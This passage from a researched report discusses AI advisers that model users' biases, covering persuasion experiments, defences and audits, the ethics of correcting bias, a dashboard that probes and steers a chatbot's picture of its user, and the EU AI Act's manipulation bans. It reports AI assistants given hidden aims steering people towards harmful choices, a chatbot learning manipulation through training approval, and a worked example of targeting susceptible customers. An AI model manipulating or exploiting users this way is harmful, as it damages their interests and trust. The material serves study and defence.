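| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model of belief change (open models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

Personal information made the models more persuasive, but by no more than one point in any version of the experiment. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so personal information had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

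The fourth row matters most for advisers that model their users. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, just as an adviser could choose its advice. This method helped the open models far more than personal details did, although the average gain was only 0.63 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively. Predicting how people respond to a message can therefore be useful even when a description of the person adds little.

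An inaccurate description of the user can make persuasion less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic appeals for donations with appeals written for the recipient or for a different sort of person. The correctly personalised appeals raised more money than the generic ones in one of its two studies, while the wrongly personalised ones did worse in both.

### Why the studies disagree

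The results on personalisation conflict less than they seem to, because the corrected debate experiment is compatible with a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and because the studies personalised in different ways. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best and by how much, rather than whether it works at all, since a persuader can always ignore what it knows about someone.

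Most studies have tried only a narrow range of personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that they usually tell the model to use a person's opinions or demographic traits. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that demographic traits reveal little about a person's biases. A 45-year-old nurse with a degree may be strongly influenced by the first number she sees, or hardly at all. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions a related finding that people preferred a model trained on their past choices between answers to one that had only been given information about them in its instructions.

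The comparison group may also have had some of the benefit of personalization, because a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the user writes. If a user says she worries about losing her savings, the chatbot learns more about how to persuade her than it would from her age. This could be one reason conversations persuaded people more than fixed messages.

None of these persuasion experiments measured participants' biases and then tried to exploit them. A direct test could adapt Swaroop and colleagues' design. Researchers would first measure how strongly each person over-relies on advice or anchors on an irrelevant number. The adviser would then receive that person's results, someone else's, or none, and try to steer the person towards a slightly worse but harmless option. If people did no worse when the adviser had their own results than in the other two conditions, the individual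 model would not have helped the adviser steer them.

Even a modest ability to identify susceptible people could help an exploiter, because it also shows whom to leave alone. Suppose half of a shop's customers accept a bad recommendation 60% of the time, and the other half 20%. The shop earns $10 when a customer accepts. When a customer refuses, they trust the shop less, which costs it $5. The table shows the results for 100 customers.

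| Who receives the bad recommendation | Accept | Refuse | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | $100 |
| Only the more susceptible half | 30 | 20 | $200 |

Targeting doubles the profit and cuts the number of customers with a reason to complain by two-thirds. If refusals cost the shop nothing, it would earn more by trying to exploit every customer, and the user model would be useless. Modelling individual biases may therefore be most dangerous where reputation matters, because targeting would help a company exploit some customers without losing the trust of the rest. An experiment that measures only average persuasion would not detect this danger.

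### Defences

Telling people they are talking to an AI is unlikely to be enough. In the debates, participants recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for whether people thought their opponent was an AI, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal information over a human without it fell only from 81.2% to 70.2%. People who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards its side, though their change of opinion may have influenced their guess rather than the reverse.

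Warning people about the AI's purpose has also had limited effect. Costello and colleagues' chatbot still changed people's minds when they knew its aim in advance. However, it was arguing against false beliefs, and people should be persuaded by good evidence, so the result does not rule out that a warning would help them resist bad arguments.

Users' own suspicions are a weak safeguard. In the money problems, 13.2% of people whose assistant had a hidden aim mentioned signs of one in their feedback, as did 28.9% of those whose assistant also had a list of tactics. In the emotional problems, fewer than one in ten did with either assistant. Between 76% and 87% of people found these assistants helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so some participants may have had doubts they did not mention. The more suspicious group made harmful choices about as often as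 the other group, which suggests that noticing a tactic may not be enough to resist it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) uses this distinction to test warnings. The tool monitors conversations for dark patterns, tactics that push users towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The experiment compares a lesson about these tactics before the conversation with warnings that appear as they happen, each with and without a cognitive forcing step that makes people stop and think. It measures how many of the planted tactics people flag and, separately, whether they go along with the AI's choice, because a warning could help people notice the tactics without changing their decisions.

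Software can look for manipulative language on the user's behalf, but removing it may not remove the influence. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt, two of the most common tactics, were associated with less change in the AI's favour, while casting doubt on other sources of information and blaming an outside group were associated with more. A low count of manipulative phrases is therefore poor evidence that an adviser is harmless, though a filter could still be worthwhile because people have reason to object to manipulation even when it fails.

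The most persuasive political chatbots relied on many more claims than a person could check during a conversation, and an automatic fact-checker might catch some of the false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims for their research, but did not test whether showing users the results would protect them. A fact-checker would also miss true facts selected to mislead. The adversary in the first game, for instance, paid every reward it had assigned to the square a person chose.

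Li and Yin recommend protecting records that others could use to model people's behaviour, and teaching people how to interpret explanations, but they tested neither measure. Restricting access to records would make it harder to target a particular person, but would protect less against methods that rely on general patterns of behaviour. Data from fewer than 100 volunteers per task was enough to alter explanations, and the adversary in the self-control game used no information about the individual.

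An auditor with access to the AI could detect altered explanations by recomputing the explanation for each case and comparing it with what users saw. This would catch altered scores even when they still supported the recommendation. The method would be harder to apply to a chat assistant, which has no single correct explanation to compare with. An auditor could instead send the assistant the same question from accounts with different histories and check whether less careful users receive recommendations that earn the company more. Neither audit has been tested against an adviser that was trying to avoid detection.

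## When correcting a bias is legitimate: consent, disclosure and law

An adviser that corrects biases can use the same methods as one that exploits them, as Li and Yin showed by altering explanations. Even a designer who wants to help has to decide what counts as a mistake and whether the user should know about the correction.

### Three standards for calling a choice biased

Suppose a woman who will retire in 30 years saves $200 a month in an account that pays 5% a year, compounded monthly. She expects to have about $100,000 when she retires. When she opened the account, she told her AI assistant that she wanted to save $300 a month. A pension planner who looked at her income would recommend $450. The assistant's advice depends on the standard it uses to judge her saving.

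| Standard | Her mistake | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | She underestimates compound interest | "You will have about $166,000" |
| Her own considered goal | She saves $100 a month less than she planned | "Save $300 a month" |
| An outside view of her welfare | Her plan itself is too modest | "Save $450 a month" |

The correct answer is the hardest of these standards to dispute, but it doesn't determine how much she should save. It could even lead her to save less. If she only wanted $100,000, she would learn that about $120 a month is enough.

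The legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours using the woman's own goals as the standard. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he writes that nudges, which change how choices are presented but leave every option open, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But people judge differently at different times. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests building a "digital twin", a model of what a user values, and adjusting the assistant to it every week or month. The twin would give more weight to a stated goal, such as saving for retirement, than to repeated "likes" for risky stocks. However, the team also notes that people's preferences can shift dramatically with the options on offer and how they are presented, and this applies to stated goals too. The woman may have said $300 only because the sign-up screen suggested it, or she may have had a child since then.

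Her later approval does not prove the advice was good either. If the assistant talks her into saving $450 and she is glad ten years later, the advice may have been good, or the assistant may have changed what she wants.

An outsider can help someone whose goals rest on a mistake, such as a belief that the state pension will cover her rent. Sunstein argues in *The Storrs Lectures* that errors of judgment can sometimes justify paternalism. But the outsider may count only what is easy to measure. For instance, a robo-adviser that maximised its client's Sharpe ratio could override a real wish for safety.

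For a diagnosis, the three standards nearly always agree, because doctor, patient and hospital all want the right answer. Disputes about medical aids are therefore mostly about how to reach it. In advice on savings, diet or careers, labeling a choice as biased often depends on a judgment about what the person should want.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what manipulation is. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat it as hidden influence at its core. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A third view is that manipulating people means exploiting their weaknesses, including their biases.

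The table applies these accounts to three ways of correcting a doctor who misuses an aid's advice.

| Design | Is it hidden? | Does it bypass reason? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing 94% when the evidence justifies 80% | Yes | Partly: she reasons, but from a false figure | It relies on her bias, but in order to help her |
| Withholding advice she would over-rely on | Yes, if she does not know why the aid is silent | No | No, it avoids triggering the bias |
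| Telling her about the suspected bias | No | No, if she can examine the evidence | Only if the aim is to make her defer |

The inflated figure shows a gap in the second account. The doctor may deliberate carefully and still be misled, because the aid gave her an inflated figure to deliberate about. A defender of that account could call this deception, a separate wrong from manipulation. How the third account classifies the case depends on whether exploiting someone requires making her worse off. If it does, well-meant inflation is not manipulation under that account, however strongly the doctor would object on finding out.

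The hidden-influence account gives the clearest reason to reject the inflated figure, but it may also rule out acceptable practices, since good teachers often hold back an answer without saying so. For an aid that withholds advice, general notice seems a reasonable compromise. The doctor knows that the aid sometimes withholds advice and on what grounds, but does not receive an explanation every time.

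Telling a doctor about her bias can go wrong, because tests for over-reliance also flag some careful users. The aid could avoid a false accusation by reporting only what it observed, for example that she accepted the wrong answer on two test cases, and leaving the conclusion to her. A maker that profits from scans could also have its aid tell a cautious doctor that she under-relies on its advice, so that she doubts herself and orders more scans. That influence would be open and appeal to her reason, but it would still exploit a weakness.

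### Choice engines and their critics

Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, defends choice engines, which are AI systems that help consumers choose. Many people lack information or have biases that lead them to impose costs on their future selves, which Sunstein calls internalities. For example, they might buy a cheap fridge that uses a lot of electricity. A choice engine could tell each buyer what the fridge will cost to run in her own home. Because people care about different things, Sunstein insists that choice engines be personalised and leave people a great deal of freedom to choose. In *Brave new world?*, he adds that the law could authorise or even require them, and that they might also take account of costs to others, such as pollution.

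His position is strengthened by the argument, which he and the economist Richard Thaler have long made, that there is often no neutral way to present a choice. A website that sells fridges, for example, has to list one of them first. If nobody arranges the list to suit the customer, the seller will arrange it in its own interest.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, prefer interventions that build people's competence, which they call boosts. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it is hard to carry out in secret, and she can go on using the skill afterwards. One well-known boost is to present risks as counts of people instead of probabilities. For the doctor who gave the scan half its proper weight, an aid could present the evidence like this:

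- Of 100 patients with these symptoms, 30 have a clot.
- The scan looks like this in 24 of those 30, and in 14 of the other 70.
- So 24 of the 38 patients with such a scan have a clot, which is 63%.

Every figure is true, and she can check the reasoning and apply it to another scan. Inflating the confidence to 94% would lead her to the same estimate, but it would mislead her about the scan and she would learn nothing from it.

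Sunstein could reply that people cannot become competent at everything. Someone who buys a fridge once in 15 years has little reason to study energy prices. The evidence on AI advice also partly supports him, since Buçinca and colleagues found it much easier to improve people's decisions than their skills. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff could answer that dependence has a drawback that short experiments miss. A person who relies on a choice engine has to trust its owner every time, even after the owner changes, and the benefit of the Behavioural Insights Team's chatbot disappeared when the team took it away. The better approach probably depends on how often a decision comes up. A radiologist who reads thousands of scans can use what a boost teaches often enough to justify the time it takes, but a first-time house buyer may never get to use what she learned.

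In *"Hypernudge"*, Yeung (2017) is more concerned with power. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne does so for everyone, and any customer can see it. A data-driven nudge can differ from person to person and change as the system learns, so the people it affects cannot easily compare what they were shown. Yeung argues that individual notice and consent do not resolve the problem, especially when companies design the nudges for profit. Sunstein also warns that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit biases, and he relies on regulation and freedom of choice to prevent it. But a user cannot opt out of an adjustment she does not know about, so freedom of choice protects her only if the engine discloses what it adjusts. Yeung's criticism also applies to boosts, because a company could choose to teach only the skills that help it sell.

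Critics also doubt that a choice engine can know enough. Rizzo and Whitman named *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among individuals. They quote Sunstein's 2021 concession that planners might claim to find a bias where there is none, have bad incentives or be biased themselves, though he still thought a corrective response was worth considering. An AI that observes someone for years may know far more than a planner, but it would still have trouble using its records to separate that person's biases from their preferences.

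Sunstein treats John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty largely as a point about information, that people usually know their own circumstances best. If that were the whole case for liberty, it would weaken as AI learned more. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* accepts for the sake of argument that AI could know better than the individual, but still objects that an engine steers people towards choices they would not have made, and that an opt-out does not make this compatible with liberty. That objection seems too strong for simple corrections of fact, since telling a buyer what a fridge costs to run gives her a relevant reason without taking anything from her. It is more convincing when an engine ranks the options by what it predicts she will want next year.

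### Does disclosure defeat the purpose?

Experiments on defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing, suggest that corrections can sometimes work even when disclosed, so designers don't always have to choose between honesty and effectiveness. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the medical treatment someone would want if too ill to decide. The default still influenced participants who were told about it, either before they filled in the form or afterwards, with a chance to revise their choices. Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found that a default also raised donations for climate protection when participants were told of its likely influence, its purpose or both.

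These results show that a default can work without secrecy, but not that people endorsed it. Some may have agreed with the suggestion, while others may have found changing it too much trouble or been unable to ignore it. Unlike a default, an inflated confidence figure makes a claim about the world, so it stops working once the doctor learns that it is inflated. Facts remain more effective after disclosure, as Costello and colleagues found with their chatbot.

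Before building a correction, a designer can ask whether it would still work if the user knew exactly how it worked. If not, it probably depends on a false belief. Withholding advice can pass this test if the explanation given to the user is complete. Suppose an aid shows advice only when its conclusion differs from the doctor's and it predicts that she will follow the advice. She needs to know both conditions, because if she knows only the first, she will take silence as agreement even when the aid has withheld a warning it predicted she would ignore.

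Probe questions do not work if users can recognise them, but a hospital can tell doctors that some training cases will contain wrong advice without saying which. A doctor can then consent to the method in general without knowing when it is being used. She could agree to inflated figures in the same way, but she would then have reason to discount every figure she saw. Her consent would also not cover her patients, who bear the risk if the adjustment is wrong, and it would count for little if her employer required it. Consent is simpler for a saver who lets an assistant argue against her impulses, because the money is her own.

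### Showing users what the system assumes about them

Users can object to a wrong picture of themselves only if they can see it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display for this purpose, using LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. They wanted to find where the model represented a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status:

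1. Language models wrote 13,900 conversations with users who had a known trait.
2. After each one, the researchers added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's internal activity as a list of 5,120 numbers.
3. For each category, such as "older adult", they fitted a weight to every number. A logistic function turned the weighted sum into the probability that the user belonged to it.

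The best of these probes were right 94–98% of the time on conversations held back for testing. To change the model's picture of the user, the researchers fitted a second set of weights and used it as a direction *v* in which to push the internal activity *x*:

new *x* = *x* + *N* × *v*

Here *N* sets the strength of the push. GPT-4 correctly identified which version of an answer was meant for which kind of user in 93–100% of tests. Some changes affected content as well as style. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

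The dashboard displayed each guess with a percentage, and users could set a trait or rule it out with arrows. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below their accuracy on artificial conversations. Over all turns, the guesses were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

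Participants strongly wanted to see the user model, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average, although five found its guesses about them uncomfortable and seven had privacy concerns. Nearly half used the dashboard's controls to discover biased answers. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and a man planning ten days in the Maldives received an eight-day itinerary after setting his status to low. The participants were unusually well placed to discover such unequal treatment, as 16 of the 19 were students or researchers.

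The dashboard displayed traits rather than biases. A version for the doctor might show that she accepts nine in ten high-confidence recommendations, and let her dispute the record or switch off the correction. The people who most overrate how careful they are might be the first to switch it off. A user should arguably have that right when the advice is about her own savings. A hospital has better grounds to keep the correction on, as long as the doctor can see it, because patients' safety is at stake.

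*Neural Transparency* (2025), a later study, gives reason for caution about what displays achieve. People designing chatbots for emotional support saw a prediction, based on the model's internal activity, of the personality their instructions would produce. They consistently misjudged this personality themselves, so they had much to gain from the display. It significantly raised their trust but did not change their behaviour as the researchers had expected. A display that makes people trust a system more without changing how they use it could add to over-reliance.

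Commercial chatbots already let users read and delete stored memories. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), which studied how people react to seeing a model's inferences about them, points out that an inference goes beyond what the user has stated. A memory page might list that a user is a doctor but omit the system's guess that she defers to confident advice, which is the more important information when an adviser corrects biases.

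The Behavioural Insights Team proposes that an assistant raise a suspected bias in conversation. If a user who wanted steady, long-term saving drifts towards riskier, shorter-term investments, the assistant would describe the shift, note that it followed her own feedback, and ask whether it was deliberate or whether she would like to revisit her goals. She can then decide which standard her choices should be judged by. If she has changed her mind, the system can update her goal instead of treating the change as a bias. The team also recommends that an assistant be open about its intention when it offers a different perspective.

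The proposal is untested, and asking a question can also steer the user. An assistant that asked users about drift towards risk but never about drift towards excessive caution would push them in one direction while appearing to leave the decision to them. Repeating a question after a user has answered it would also pressure them.

### The European Union's two bans

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that could apply to an adviser that models its users. Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from a German regulator. Two days later, the Commission published its interpretation, which is not binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban on manipulation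 into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and she decides differently as a result.
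- The decision causes significant harm to her, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation does not require intent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval during training, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm.

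The ban on exploitation protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But an authority does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people are already less able to protect themselves.

An ordinary cognitive bias is not a protected vulnerability under this second ban. A middle-aged doctor who anchors on the first number she sees is not in a protected group, and the Commission excludes even loneliness, since anyone may experience it. Her bias can still matter under the ban on manipulation, because the Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but for highly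 personalised manipulation they may consider the effect on a specific individual. A company that targeted the most gullible 2% of its users therefore could not defend itself by arguing that most people would have resisted.

#### Persuasion and the harm threshold

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to weigh the information and choose freely. Personalised recommendations count as persuasion if they use transparent algorithms and give users control. A hidden system that infers shoppers' emotions in order to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulation. Consent can also change the classification. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if it is transparent and its users freely agree. But awareness alone does not make an influence lawful, because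 the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The default experiments are relevant here because disclosure left the effect in place.

The harm threshold excludes much that people might call manipulation. To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how lasting and reversible the harm is. A shop that uses a customer's biases to sell her a slightly worse kettle probably wouldn't cause significant harm, but it could still break EU consumer law, which has no such threshold.

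The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The ban does not cover it because the discomfort is temporary and users' health improves. The bans therefore do not settle whether covert correction is legitimate. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could object to the chatbot even though it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

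The inflated confidence figure could count as a deceptive technique, because it presents misleading information to change a decision. It may cause no harm if the adjustment suits the doctor. But the same figure led her colleague, who gives the aid full weight, to treat a patient he should not have treated. The ban covers harm to other people, so harm to the patient counts. Whether an authority would apply the ban would depend on how serious and foreseeable such errors were, and on whether the maker had taken steps to prevent them.

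#### Amendments and enforcement to December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The amendment did not change the wording of either earlier ban.

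The amendment also changes who enforces the Act. The Commission's AI Office alone now supervises providers whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions. It would normally supervise a company's chat assistant built on the company's own model. National authorities would generally still supervise a diagnostic aid that another company built on the same model, and any diagnostic aid that EU product law regulates as a medical device.

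Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties are separate from the powers over AI models that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. Those powers let it evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

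In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules to incidents at AI laboratories, not to the manipulation of users. No penalty under either ban appears to have become public by early December 2026.

Proving a case against a personalised adviser would be difficult, because each user sees something different and may never learn what others saw. The amended Act helps by letting the AI Office order a company to provide access to its system, explain how it works and preserve data. With that access, investigators could compare the advice different users received.
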